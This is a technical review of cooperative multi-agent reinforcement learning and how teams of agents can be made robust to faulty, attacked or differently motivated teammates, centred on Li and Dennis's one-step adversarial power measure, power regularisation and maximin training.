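# Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Setting for Studying Failures Caused by Partners and Adversaries

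## What a cooperative team is trained to do, and what the objective leaves out

Cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning (cooperative MARL) is a branch of machine learning in which several agents learn by trial and error to maximise a single shared reward. An agent is any program that observes a situation and chooses actions, such as one that controls a drone, a traffic light or a unit in a computer game. *A Survey of Progress on Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Open Environment* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) lists path planning, autonomous driving and voltage control in power grids among the applications.

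A cooperative team can withstand the malfunction of one agent when the others can cover for it, but training on a shared reward does not ensure that they can. People often expect such systems to be robust because, as Maisonhaute, Soulié and Michel (2026) note in *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems*, one agent's malfunction does not necessarily bring down the whole system. Li and Dennis (2023), however, argue in *The Benefits of Power Regularization in Cooperative Reinforcement Learning* that training on task reward alone, meaning the reward for doing the job itself, can produce teams in which one failing or hostile member ruins the result for everyone. Researchers study this problem in small simulated teams by deliberately breaking or corrupting one member, measuring what the team loses, and testing remedies.

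### Reinforcement learning with a single agent

In reinforcement learning, an agent repeatedly observes the state of its environment, a description of everything relevant at that moment, and picks an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a number called the reward. The agent's policy, written π, is the rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. The agent learns by adjusting its policy to get higher rewards. An episode is one run from a starting state to an end state or a time limit.

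Actions can pay off late, so the agent maximises the discounted return, a weighted sum of all the rewards to come:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … = Σ γ^t r_t

Here r_t is the reward at step t, and γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. A reward 100 steps away counts about 37% as much as the same reward now if γ = 0.99, and almost nothing if γ = 0.9.

Many algorithms estimate a Q-value, Q(s, a), which is the expected return after taking action a in state s. An agent with good estimates can choose the action with the highest Q-value. Policy-gradient algorithms instead change the policy directly, in the direction that raises the expected return. Actor-critic algorithms combine the two approaches. The "actor" is the policy, and the "critic" estimates values that guide the actor's updates.

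### From one agent to a team

The standard model for several agents is the Markov game, also called a stochastic game. It consists of N agents, a set of states, a set of actions for each agent, a transition function T, a reward function R_i for each agent, and a discount factor. All agents act at the same time, and the next state and every agent's reward depend on the joint action, which is the combination of all their actions. The rewards may conflict, as in a contest. In the fully cooperative case, they are identical (R₁ = R₂ = … = R_N).

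A robot in a warehouse rarely sees the whole warehouse. The decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP, adds this restriction to the cooperative game. As Amato (2024), in *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution*, sets it out, each agent receives only its own observation at each step and chooses its action from its own history of observations and actions, while the team receives one joint reward. The set of all agents' policies is the joint policy, π = (π₁, …, π_N), and the aim is to find the joint policy with the highest value of

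J(π) = E[Σ γ^t r_t]

The E stands for the average over starting states, chance events in the environment, and the actions the policies select. Amato notes that solving an ordinary single-agent problem exactly takes time polynomial in its size, while solving a finite-horizon Dec-POMDP exactly takes essentially doubly exponential time in the worst case. Practical algorithms therefore approximate the optimum.

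A shared reward also makes it hard to tell which agent earned it, a problem known as credit assignment. Maisonhaute and colleagues give the example of two agents gathering resources, where agent A walks away from a resource just as agent B collects one. The team receives a reward of +1, and A may learn that walking away was a good idea. Losses are also hard to attribute, since a drop in the team's reward does not show which agent caused it.

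In game theory, an agent's policy is a best response if no other policy would give the agent a higher expected return while its partners keep theirs. A joint policy in which every agent plays a best response to the others is a Nash equilibrium. When the reward is shared, any joint policy with the highest possible J is a Nash equilibrium, because an agent that could raise its own return alone would raise J as well. But a team can also get stuck in a Nash equilibrium with a lower J, which it can improve only if two or more agents change their policies at once.

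Both definitions take the partners' policies as given. A Nash equilibrium guarantees that no agent gains by departing from it, but it doesn't limit how much a departure would hurt the other agents.

### Central training, separate action

Most current work uses centralised training with decentralised execution. During training, the learning algorithm may use any available information, including the true state and the other agents' policies. According to *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024), this phase typically takes place in a simulator. After training, each agent acts on its own history alone. So unless the designers add a communication channel, a deployed agent gets no notice that a partner has broken down and has to infer it from what it observes.

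Value decomposition networks (VDN) learn one Q-function per agent and train the sum of these functions to match the team's return. A sum is largest when each of its terms is largest, so after training every agent can pick its own best action without consulting the others. But a sum cannot exactly represent a payoff in which one agent's contribution depends on another agent's action.

*QMIX* (Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues, 2018) loosens that restriction by replacing the sum with a small neural network that mixes the agents' values. The network's weights are kept non-negative so that raising any single agent's value can never lower the team's (∂Q_tot/∂Q_i ≥ 0). A reward that arrives only when every member does its part fits this form, but not VDN's sum. QMIX still cannot exactly represent cases where an agent's best action depends on what the others choose at the same moment.

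*Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments* (2017) introduced MADDPG (multi-agent deep deterministic policy gradient). Each agent has an actor that uses only its own observation, and a critic that takes in every agent's action during training. The method suits continuous actions, such as how hard to push. Amato wrote in 2024 that MADDPG was no longer widely used, although the use of its centralised critic had spread. Researchers still use MADDPG to study robustness. *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2025) tested it alongside two other algorithms.

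Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is a policy-gradient method for single agents. It compares the probability of an action under the new policy with its probability under the old one, and multiplies this ratio ρ by the advantage A, an estimate of how much better the action turned out than the policy's average. To keep any one update from changing the policy too much, PPO clips the ratio to a narrow band around 1 and maximises

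min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A)

where ε sets the width of the band. MAPPO is the multi-agent version. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games* (2021), Yu, Velu and colleagues gave PPO a value function that receives global information during training, left the policies with local observations only, and found that this simple recipe matched or beat more specialised methods on most of their tasks.

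### The test environments

Four families of simulated tasks recur in this research. The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC) consists of small battles from the video game StarCraft II. Each agent controls one unit and sees only its surroundings, and the team wins by defeating all enemy units. Trained teams are very good at this. With one choice of input to the value function, MAPPO reached a median win rate above 90% on 20 of the 23 maps that Yu and colleagues report. These win rates are for intact teams and don't measure how a team performs when one unit stops firing.

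Level-Based Foraging is a grid world in which agents and food items have numerical levels. Agents next to an item can collect it only if their levels add up to at least the item's level. Some food therefore requires several agents at once, and if one is missing, the others may be unable to collect it.

Overcooked, modelled on a cooking video game, puts two agents in a small kitchen. In the version Li and Dennis use, the agents carry ingredients to a pot one at a time, cook the soup, put it on a plate and deliver it. Each agent has six actions: moving in four directions, staying put, and "interact", which covers everything from picking up an onion to serving. Agents can't take ingredients out of a pot, so one misplaced tomato spoils an onion soup.

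The particle environments are even simpler. *Reducing Overestimation Bias in Multi-Agent Domains Using Double Centralized Critics* (2019) describes them as two-dimensional spaces in which agents move by exerting a force on themselves. In cooperative navigation, agents spread out to reach a set of landmarks. *Scalability Bottlenecks in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2023) describes predator-prey as a task in which predators work together to block faster prey.

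### Where the objective is blind

The gap in J becomes visible once the average is written out. Take a fully observed game for simplicity, and let τ be a trajectory, meaning one complete sequence of states and joint actions. Its probability under the joint policy π is

P(τ | π) = ρ₀(s₀) × Π_t [π₁(a₁,t | s_t) × … × π_N(a_N,t | s_t) × T(s_{t+1} | s_t, a_t)]

where ρ₀ is the distribution of starting states. If G(τ) is the discounted return of that trajectory, then

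J(π) = Σ_τ P(τ | π) G(τ)

Suppose partner j never takes action b in state s under its trained policy, so π_j(b | s) = 0. Any trajectory containing that choice has this zero as a factor in its probability, so it adds nothing to the sum. J is therefore the same whether the action lowers the team's return by one point or by a million.

The zero also removes from J everything that would follow b, so maximising J does not train the other agents to react well to it. Their neural networks will still output some action in that unfamiliar state by extrapolating from familiar ones. That action may be sensible, but the objective does not ensure it.

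Two joint policies can therefore have nearly the same J even if, when a partner does b, one team loses a little and continues while the other loses everything. If training compares them only on J, it will keep whichever scores slightly higher.

In practice, training exposes agents to some partner behaviour that the objective leaves out, because agents explore by sometimes trying random actions, especially early on. The effect is limited, though. Designers usually reduce exploration as training proceeds, and the updates in VDN and QMIX assume that every agent will take its highest-valued action from the next step onward. Amato makes a similar point about MADDPG, in which the agents act with added noise while the algorithm estimates the value of their noise-free policies. PPO does account for the mistakes a policy makes while it is still partly random, but only in proportion to their probability,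 and Li and Dennis report that their PPO agents converged towards deterministic behaviour.

Designers can build failures into the simulator, and several remedies take this approach. If a gripper jams in 2% of training episodes, J averages over the jams as it does over any other chance event, and the team will learn to allow for them. But the designer has to decide which deviations to include and how often they occur, and J does not account for the ones left out.

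A team with a high average return can also fail when no agent deviates from its trained behavior. In *Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Gross, Betten and Spieker (2026) search for starting positions from which an undisturbed team fails to cooperate. They observe that reward functions rarely capture every safety requirement, and that most earlier tests of cooperative teams focused on deliberate interference with the agents' observations or actions.

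### An assembly line with numbers

To illustrate the problem, Li and Dennis describe a group of agents that turn raw material into a product through a series of steps. The agents can work individually or form an assembly line. The line is more efficient because agents can specialise and work in batches, but any agent on it can halt production. Li and Dennis give no figures, so the ones below, which show the return per episode for a team of four agents, are invented for illustration.

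| | All four agents work | One agent fails |
|---|---|---|
| Assembly line | 10 | 0 |
| Working separately | 8 | 6 |

Training without failures compares 10 with 8 and picks the line. Now let p be the probability that one agent fails during an episode, and assume that two never fail together. The expected returns are

Assembly line: 10(1 − p)

Working separately: 8(1 − p) + 6p = 8 − 2p

The two are equal when 10 − 10p = 8 − 2p, which gives p = 0.25. The line is ahead at p = 0.05, with 9.5 against 7.9, and behind at p = 0.4, with 6 against 7.2.

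The line is therefore the right choice for anyone who cares only about average output and has good reason to think that p is well below 0.25. But training without failures amounts to assuming that p = 0, often without anyone having considered whether that is true. The threshold applies to the team as a whole, so if all four agents are equally likely to fail, p reaches 0.25 when each of them fails in only 6.25% of episodes.

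Both arrangements are Nash equilibria, so equilibrium analysis is not enough to choose between them. An agent that leaves the line cuts the team's return, and therefore its own, from 10 to 0. An agent that takes up a post on a non-existent line while the others work separately contributes nothing and cuts the return from 8 to 6. Judged by incentives, the line is the more stable arrangement, because an agent that deviates from it loses 10 rather than 2. That larger loss also makes the line fragile if a member leaves for some reason other than its own reward. Li and Dennis base their measure of power on this kind of loss, namely how much a partner could lower the expected return of the "ego agent" (the agent whose point of view they take) by choosing its worst action for one step.

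### Three reasons a partner might deviate

A deviation is any action by a partner that differs from what its trained policy would do. Li and Dennis name three causes. A system failure is a fault, such as a crash, a stuck actuator or a controller that outputs random actions. In an adversarial attack, someone who wants the team to do badly chooses a partner's actions or feeds false input to an agent. In an incentive change, a partner starts to pursue a reward other than the shared one, without necessarily aiming to harm the team. For example, a delivery robot might start to prioritize saving its battery over the team's deliveries.

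Li and Dennis observe that people generally treat these as separate problems, and argue for tackling them together. In the formula for P(τ | π), each cause replaces the partner's policy π_j with some other policy π̂_j and leaves the rest of the team's policies unchanged. The loss is J(π) − J(π̂_j, π_−j), where π_−j stands for the policies of everyone except j. This expression doesn't include the reason for the replacement. A team in which no partner's actions can reduce J much therefore has some protection against all three causes, and its designers need not guess which one will occur.

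This argument is about the form of the loss. Li and Dennis did not run experiments comparing the three causes, and the size of the loss can vary enormously with π̂_j, partly because some deviations last longer than others. Suppose the assembly line earns 10 at every step, indefinitely, with γ = 0.99, so its discounted return is 10/(1 − 0.99) = 1,000. The team loses 10 if a partner freezes for a single step and the full 1,000 if the partner stops for good. A glitch may be brief, while a change of incentives tends to last. Li and Dennis's measure covers one step, and they leave longer deviations to future work.

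The damage a partner does also depends on its intent. A faulty Overcooked agent that picks among its six actions at random will choose the most damaging one about a sixth of the time, while an attacker can choose it every time and wait for the worst moment. With an attacker, p in the assembly-line example is no longer a frequency that can be estimated from maintenance records. If the attacker can disable one agent at will, the assembly line scores 0 and working separately scores 6, so working separately is better. A partner with changed incentives is harder to classify, since it may keep helping where its new goal overlaps with the old one.

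Attackers and learning partners can also adapt to what the team does. A jammed gripper stays jammed in the same way after the team finds a workaround, but an attacker can study the workaround and defeat it. A partner that is still learning to pursue its own reward may defeat it as a side effect.

An experiment therefore needs a threat model, which states what the fault or attacker can change, when, and with what knowledge. Researchers do not always classify failures by cause. *Distributionally Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Robust Value Factorization* (2026) divides earlier work mainly by whether the problem lies in the teammates, the observations and messages, or the model of the environment, so a false observation belongs to the same category whether it comes from a dirty lens or a saboteur. Li and colleagues disturb actions with random policies, policies that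 greedily choose the worst immediate action, and policies trained to do as much damage as possible. Random policies are a fair stand-in for faults and the other two for attacks, but none of them represents a partner that merely has a different goal.

### Why study failures in this setting

In a simulator the reward is exact, so the harm from a failure is the difference between the team's returns with and without it, and nobody has to judge how badly things went. Because the reward is shared, a lower return is a loss for the whole team, whereas in a game with mixed motives one agent's loss may be another's gain.

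Faults are also repeatable, because an experimenter can run the same disturbance from the same starting states on a hundred different teams. One way to create a disturbance is to replace one agent's policy π with the mixture (1 − ε)π + επ̂, which follows the disturbing policy π̂ a fraction ε of the time. Li and colleagues set ε to 0.2 when they disturb a single agent. They also start some episodes from an already disturbed state, so that they can measure robustness, the return a team keeps during a disturbance, separately from resilience, the return it earns once the disturbance is over.

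The simulator also makes it easy to test what a partner could have done. The experimenter saves the state, lets the partner take its usual action, records the return, then resets and tries each alternative in turn. One of Li and Dennis's two training methods requires this kind of reset, but trying every action and playing each one out to the end was so slow that they did it only once every several hundred training iterations. The same comparison is seldom possible with physical robots, because nobody can return the warehouse to the exact state it was in before the mistake.

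## Theory: measuring how much one agent can cost another

Training a team not to depend too heavily on any one member requires a measure of that dependence. Li and Dennis propose one that covers only influence on reward, because a training algorithm can optimise such a measure. They do not claim that it is the most general or most correct definition of power.

### One-step adversarial power

Let i be the ego agent and j one of its partners. The one-step adversarial power of j over i in state s, when the team follows the joint policy π, is

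power(i, j | s, π) = r + E[U_i(s′)] − min over a_j of ( r_{a_j} + E[U_i(s′_{a_j})] )

The first two terms describe normal operation, in which every agent follows π. Here r is the reward that i receives at this step, and U_i(s′) is the task return that i can expect from the next state s′ onward. The terms in brackets repeat the calculation, except that partner j takes some action a_j instead of its usual one, which gives i the reward r_{a_j} and leads to the state s′_{a_j}. The minimum selects the action that gives i the lowest total. From the next step on, j follows its trained policy again.

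Q-values make the formula shorter. Write V_i(s) for the return that i expects in state s under π, and Q_i(s, a_j) for the return it expects if j takes action a_j once and everyone otherwise follows π. Then

power(i, j | s, π) = V_i(s) − min over a_j of Q_i(s, a_j)

Suppose a partner in Overcooked has six actions, which would give the ego agent expected returns of 100, 99, 99, 98, 95 and 40, and the partner's trained policy always takes the first. The partner's power is then 100 − 40 = 60. Power is never negative, because V_i(s) is the ego agent's expected return averaged over the actions that j normally takes, and an average cannot fall below the minimum. The minimum only needs to be taken over single actions, because a random mixture does no more damage than the worst action in it.

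A partner's power depends on the state and on every agent's policy. The same partner might have a power of 60 while the ego agent uses a shared pot, and none once the ego agent moves to its own pot. An agent can therefore reduce a partner's power over it by changing its own behaviour.

A partner can harm an agent and still have no power over it. Li and Dennis give a game in which the second player receives −10, −9 or −8 depending only on its own action. All of the first player's actions are equally bad for the second player, so the normal return and the minimum are the same and the power is zero. A warehouse robot whose motor interferes with a neighbour's sensor to the same degree whatever the robot does would also have no power over the neighbour, even though removing the robot would help. The measure captures what a partner could change by acting differently, and leaves out the harm that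 comes from having that partner in the team at all.

### Trading task reward against power

Li and Dennis then add power to the training objective as a penalty:

U_i(π | s) = U_i^task(π | s) + λ U_i^power(π | s)

The first term is the expected task return from state s. With two agents, U_i^power is minus the sum of the partner's power over i in all the states the team visits from s onwards. The weight λ is the number of points of task return the agent would give up to remove one point of summed power.

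With more than two agents, Li and Dennis average the power of all the partners at each step and leave the best way of combining these values to future work. An average suits random faults, in which any partner is equally likely to fail, better than it suits attacks. Three partners with powers of 9, 0 and 0 incur the same penalty as three with a power of 3 each, but an attacker who can choose which partner to take over will choose the first and reduce the agent's return by 9.

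Li and Dennis's Attack-Defense game shows the trade-off in a single step. Two players each choose X, Y or Z, and the ego agent's rewards are as follows.

| Ego agent's action | Partner plays X or Y | Partner plays Z |
|---|---|---|
| X | 3 | 0 |
| Y | 2 | 2 |
| Z | 0 | 0 |

The partner's rewards mirror these, so playing Z earns the partner nothing. A partner that maximises its own reward has no reason to play Z, and both players choosing X is a Nash equilibrium with 3 points each. But an ego agent that plays X loses all 3 points if the partner plays Z, so the partner has a power of 3 over it. If the ego agent plays Y, the partner's power is 0. Under the penalised objective, X is worth 3 − 3λ and Y is worth 2, so the two are equal at λ = 1/3 and Y is better when λ is larger.

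In this game, λ can also be read as a probability. If the partner plays Z a fraction λ of the time, X earns 3(1 − λ) + 0λ on average, which is again 3 − 3λ. The same calculation gives the thresholds in a larger version of the game, where the attack is called F.

| Ego agent's action | Normal reward | Reward under attack | Power | Best when λ is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | −2 | 5 | below 0.2 |
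| B | 2.5 | 0 | 2.5 | 0.2 to 0.4 |
| C | 2 | 0.75 | 1.25 | 0.4 to 0.67 |
| D | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.67 to 1 |
| E | 1 | 1 | 0 | above 1 |

In the last row, the objective selects E, even though E earns less than D in normal play and no more under attack. For a one-step game, the objective can be rewritten as (1 − λ) × normal reward + λ × reward under attack. When λ exceeds 1, the weight on the normal reward is negative, so the agent can score higher by lowering that reward.

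### Why the penalty has to apply in every state

If the agents maximised this objective only from the starting state s₀, the penalty would cover power only in the states that the team passes through in normal operation. A state that the team can reach only through a deviation would affect the objective only through the minimum in the power formula. A higher task return after the deviation raises that minimum and lowers the power, which improves the objective. The objective would not penalise the power that partners have after the deviation, so the best behaviour from then on would be whatever earns the most task reward.

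The assembly line from the previous section shows this result if the choice of arrangement is treated as a one-step game. The line earns 10 with a power of 10, and working separately earns 8 with a power of 2. At λ = 0.3, the line is worth 7 and working separately is worth 7.4, so the team works separately. After one agent has deviated, only the rewards of 10 and 8 count in the objective, so the team forms a line that includes the agent that just failed. As Li and Dennis put it, the team gains trust in partners that may be hostile, because those partners cannot deviate again in the model.

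The same thing happens in planning for a single agent. Mannor, Mebel and Xu (2012), in *Lightning Does Not Strike Twice*, plan against an environment that may depart from its expected behaviour at most D times. The planner tracks how many departures remain. It prepares for the worst one while any remain, then plans as if the expected model were certain. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) describes the process as "stuck" once the adversary has used up its budget of departures.

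That assumption is reasonable if departures are rare and independent. If each of 100 steps has an independent 1% chance of a departure, a formula that Mannor and colleagues prove gives at least a 95% probability of no more than four departures. A storm on a helicopter's route, one of their examples, might fit this model, but a robot with a broken gripper does not, because after one failed grasp another is much more likely.

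Li and Dennis solve this by optimising the penalised objective from every state s, including states the team never reaches when nothing goes wrong.

### The power-regularising equilibrium

A policy is a power-regularised best response if it maximises U_i(π | s) in every state while the partners' policies stay fixed. A joint policy in which every agent plays such a response is a power-regularising equilibrium.

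It is not obvious that an equilibrium exists. Nash's theorem guarantees one in every finite game if agents may choose their actions at random, but it requires a fixed payoff for each combination of actions. The power penalty is not fixed in this way, because the damage that j could do depends on the probabilities with which i and the others choose their actions.

Li and Dennis get around this by building a second game, the p-adversarial game, whose payoffs are fixed. It starts in a chosen state s and works as follows:

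1. Chance picks one agent as the ego agent, and only that agent receives rewards.
2. With probability p, an adversary will act in this episode. Otherwise everyone plays as usual.
3. If the adversary acts, chance picks one time step, with every step equally likely, and one partner.
4. At that step, the adversary chooses the partner's action so as to minimise the ego agent's return. The partner then resumes its own policy.

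Li and Dennis first prove that an agent's expected return in the p-adversarial game equals its penalised objective in the original game when p = λ. They then construct an equilibrium of the p-adversarial game backwards, from the last step to the first, and use the theorem to carry it over to the original game. The adversary acts at most once, so it poses no further risk to the agents after it has acted. Li and Dennis therefore define a separate game for every starting state, in which the adversary has not yet acted.

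### What λ stands for

The theorem's p = λ is off by a factor equal to the length of the episode. Let an episode have T steps, and leave out discounting. An episode with an adversary costs the ego agent, on average, the partner's power at the step where the adversary acts. Each step has a 1/T chance of being that step, so the expected return is

U_i^task − p × (1/T) × (sum of the power at all T steps) = U_i^task + (p/T) U_i^power

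The matching weight is therefore λ = p/T. The published proof uses a deviation probability of λ/T at each step, but its last line gives the resulting coefficient as λ. In a one-step game, T is 1 and λ equals p, which is why λ worked as a probability in the Attack-Defense game.

The correction matters when choosing λ from an estimate of how often partners fail. If a designer expects one bad step in 10% of episodes, and each episode has 105 steps as in Li and Dennis's Overcooked experiments, λ should be about 0.001. Setting it to 0.1 would penalize power roughly a hundred times too heavily.

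Because p is a probability, the p-adversarial game can represent only values of λ up to 1/T, or about 0.0095 for 105 steps. Li and Dennis use λ = 0.25 in one experiment, which would require p to be about 26. One of their two training methods avoids this limit by letting the partner deviate with probability p at every step. For this method, λ is close to p as long as episodes rarely contain more than one deviation. At p = 0.25, however, an average episode would contain about 26 deviations, so the single-deviation calculation no longer applies.

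When λ is above 1/T, the objective can also reward an agent for giving up return without gaining any protection. For example, a two-step task might have two routes, where route A ends with a return of 10 and route B with a return of 8, and a partner can reduce the return to 0 at either step of either route. Route A is better in normal operation and no worse after a deviation, but its summed power is 20, against 16 for route B. At λ = 0.6, route A is worth 10 − 12 = −2 and route B is worth 8 − 9.6 = −1.6, so the agent prefers route B. The preference switches at λ = 0.5, which is 1/T for this task. In longer tasks, this problem occurs only if power stays high over many steps, so a large λ won't always cause it.

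Existence survives the correction, by a slightly different route. Start at the last step and work backwards, so that later behaviour is already fixed at each state. Then add one imaginary player for each pair of agents, whose only task is to pick the action of j that minimises i's return. With two agents, i's payoff in that state is

(1 − λ) × normal return + λ × return under the imaginary player's action + λ × U_i^power from the next state on

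Each part now has a fixed value for every combination of actions, so Nash's theorem applies directly for any λ ≥ 0. The imaginary player's best choice gives the minimum in the definition of power.

Both arguments, however, produce only a joint policy in which no agent can do better by changing its behaviour in one state while the rest of its policy stays fixed. The definition of a power-regularised best response requires the agent's whole policy to be the best one from every state at once, and sometimes no such policy exists.

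For example, let λ be 0.5, and suppose that in the first step the partner either works, which ends the game with 10 points for each agent, or deviates, which takes both agents into the Attack-Defense game. After a deviation, the ego agent should play Y, which is worth 2, rather than X, which is worth 1.5. Viewed from the start, however, a plan to play X after a deviation leaves the partner with a power of 10 − 3 = 7 and is worth 6.5, while a plan to play Y leaves it with a power of 10 − 2 = 8 and is worth only 6. No policy is therefore best both from the start and after the deviation.

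This is the problem of trust after failure again. An agent that could commit in advance would plan to rely on a partner after its first failure, while an agent that decides afresh in each state would not. The second is preferable for safety, and the proof gives this kind of equilibrium.

### Deviations that last longer than one step

One-step power would be of little use if it put no limit on the damage from a longer deviation. An older result supplies that limit. Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, proved what researchers now call the performance difference lemma. It expresses the gap between two policies as a sum of one-step differences. When partner j switches from its trained policy to another policy π̂_j and the other agents keep theirs, they are simply part of the environment from j's point of view, and the lemma gives

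J(π) − J(π̂_j, π_−j) = Σ_t γ^t E[V(s_t) − Q(s_t, a_t)]

V and Q are values under the trained joint policy, and s_t and a_t are the states and actions that occur while the partner follows π̂_j.

To see why this holds, let J_m be the team's return if the partner follows π̂_j for the first m steps and its trained policy afterwards. J₀ is the normal return. J₁ differs from J₀ by one step of changed behaviour, J₂ differs from J₁ by one more, and so on. Each difference is the cost of acting differently for one step in a state that the partner's earlier actions have led to, and then returning to normal. That cost is at most the partner's power in that state, and on steps where the partner behaves normally it averages zero. If the partner deviates on k steps, which need not be consecutive, then

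loss ≤ k × (largest power in any state that the deviating partner reaches)

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) proves a bound of the same form for programs that learn by copying an expert. Such a program does worse than the expert by at most u times its expected number of mistakes, where u is the most that one mistake can reduce performance if the expert then takes over. They point out that one mistake can ruin the whole episode in the worst case, but that u stays small if the expert can recover within a few steps. For a team, low power likewise means that the other agents can recover from any single bad step once the partner is back to normal.

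The largest power in the bound has to be taken over states off the team's usual path as well, because the deviating partner determines which states occur. Suppose a warehouse robot has a power of 1 in every state on the usual path. It drops a box in one of two aisles, and the team loses 1 because the others can still use the second aisle. Then it stops in the second aisle, where it now has a power of 100. The team can lose up to 101 from the two deviations, but a bound based only on the usual path would be 2. Kakade and Langford call this kind of discrepancy a "measure mismatch" and recommend training from a wide spread of starting states.

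In the copying problem, the limit on extra cost can depend heavily on which states are used to measure the learner's error rate, ε. Ross and colleagues show that if ε is measured in the states the expert visits, the extra cost over T steps can grow as T²ε, and they note that examples reach this rate. If ε is measured in the states the learner itself visits, the limit is uTε. With T = 100, ε = 0.01 and u = 1, these limits are 100 and 1.

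Even when an agent's power is small in every state, a long enough deviation can cause a large total loss. With discounting, the loss from a permanent deviation can reach the largest power divided by 1 − γ, or 100 times the largest power when γ = 0.99. In the assembly line from the previous section, a permanent stop caused 100 times the loss of a one-step freeze, which is exactly this limit.

Limiting how far a partner can alter behaviour at each step gives even less protection. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) studies a person who follows an AI adviser's suggestions some fraction of the time. If the adviser can shift what happens at each step by at most κ, measured as a difference in probability, the total loss is at most κ/(1 − γ)² for rewards between 0 and 1. With κ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, this bound is 100, the highest possible return, so it doesn't rule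 out any possible loss. The bound based on one-step power has only one factor of 1/(1 − γ), because the power at each step already includes the later consequences of that step's action.

The bound extends to several partners if they deviate at different steps, but it fails if two deviate in the same step. In a corridor with an exit at each end, one robot blocking an exit does not harm the ego agent, but two robots blocking both exits trap it. Each robot has zero power, so their average power is also zero. *Using Feasible Action-Space Reduction by Groups to fill Causal Responsibility Gaps* (2026) calls this coupled influence, in which a group restricts another agent's options although no member does so alone. A pairwise measure cannot detect it until one of the robots has moved.

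### Other measures of power and blame

Most formal work on power in AI asks what an agent can achieve for itself. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, define the POWER of a state as the average, over many possible reward functions, of how well an agent could do from there:

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E_R[V*_R(s) − R(s)]

Here V*_R(s) is the highest return available from s under the reward function R. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent has no control over the reward for its current state. If the reward for each state is a random number between 0 and 1, a dead end has a POWER of 1/2. A state from which the agent can settle in either of two places has a POWER of 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) similarly treats an agent as more powerful if it can bring about a wider range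 of outcomes.

These measures can rank team members in the opposite order from one-step adversarial power. For example, an assembly-line robot that can only work or stop has few options and low POWER, but it can eliminate the team's entire reward. A drone with no part in the task has many options if it can fly anywhere, but it cannot affect anyone's reward.

*Understanding Action Effects through Instrumental Empowerment in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that empowerment measures an agent's greatest possible influence on future states. Empowerment does not account for whether that influence matters to anyone. An agent that can switch a lamp on or off has one bit of empowerment, and so does one that can switch the team's power supply on or off.

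Oberman objects to using POWER to measure what a person could lose, because POWER depends on an assumed distribution of reward functions and the person has only one. A cooperative team also has a single known reward. Oberman measures a person's power as the return they can guarantee whatever the adviser says, so the measure does not depend on whether the adviser ever uses its influence. This resembles the minimum in Li and Dennis's definition, except that the adviser can act against the person at every step and the person chooses the best policy against such an adviser.

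De Luca (2025), in *Mapping Power Relations*, comes closer to measuring one agent's effect on another. De Luca defines one player's power over another as the difference between what the second player receives when the first tries to help it and what it receives when the first tries to harm it, divided by the same difference when all players act together. De Luca assumes that the other players settle into a new equilibrium after the change, whereas Li and Dennis keep the other players' policies fixed. Fixed policies are the better assumption for a sudden fault in a trained team, since the other agents have no time to retrain.

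Blame and responsibility concern what agents knew and what they could have done about an outcome. *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (Friedenberg and Halpern, 2019) makes blame depend on whether agents believed they could change the likelihood of an outcome, and on what they believed doing so would cost them. A robot with a crashed controller has no such beliefs and so deserves no blame, but it can do as much damage as a saboteur with the same available actions. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2022) also notes that blame depends on an agent's beliefs, but it bases its account of responsibility on the actions that actually caused the outcome.

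Friedenberg and Halpern's method for assigning blame can handle the two robots in the corridor. They first assess the group by asking what its members could have achieved by coordinating, and then divide the group's blame with the Shapley value, which gives each member its average contribution over all the orders in which the group could have assembled. If the ego agent loses 10 only when both robots trap it, the first robot to arrive contributes 0 and the second contributes 10. Each robot is first in one of the two orders, so each one's share is 5.

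## Theory: acting well when a teammate may be faulty or hostile

One-step power measures what a partner could do to the ego agent, but it does not determine how the ego agent should act when the partner may be faulty or hostile. A single bad teammate can inflict heavy losses on an agent that trusts everyone, but the agent would give up most of what a team can earn if it trusted nobody. Researchers have tried preparing for the worst case and estimating from behaviour which teammates to trust.

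### Preparing for the worst case

Maximin training looks for the joint policy with the best worst case:

max over π of ( min over δ in D of J(π, δ) )

Here D is the set of disturbances the designer allows, and J(π, δ) is the team's expected return under disturbance δ. If D includes the failure of one agent, maximin training leads the team to work separately rather than as an assembly line, however rare such failures are. The result therefore depends heavily on which disturbances the designer includes in D.

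The method came to multi-agent learning from work on single agents. In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots while a second learner pushed them off balance and earned reward when they did badly. These robots did better than ordinarily trained ones, both when test conditions changed and when nothing was pushing them.

Li, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Minimax Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient*, applied the idea to teams. Their algorithm, M3DDPG, extends MADDPG. While it trains agent i, it assumes that all the other agents act against i, so i's critic estimates

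Q_i(s, a) = r_i + γ E[ min over the others' next actions of Q_i(s′, a′) ]

where i's own next action still comes from its policy. Nobody can compute this minimum exactly when actions are continuous and the critic is a neural network. M3DDPG instead starts from each partner's usual action and moves it one small step in the direction that lowers Q_i fastest:

ε_j = −α × ∂Q_i/∂a_j

This makes the other agents slightly adversarial, to a degree set by α. Li, Wu and colleagues point out that a small α can leave the policy far from the true maximin solution, while a large α makes the approximation so poor that agents may fail to learn.

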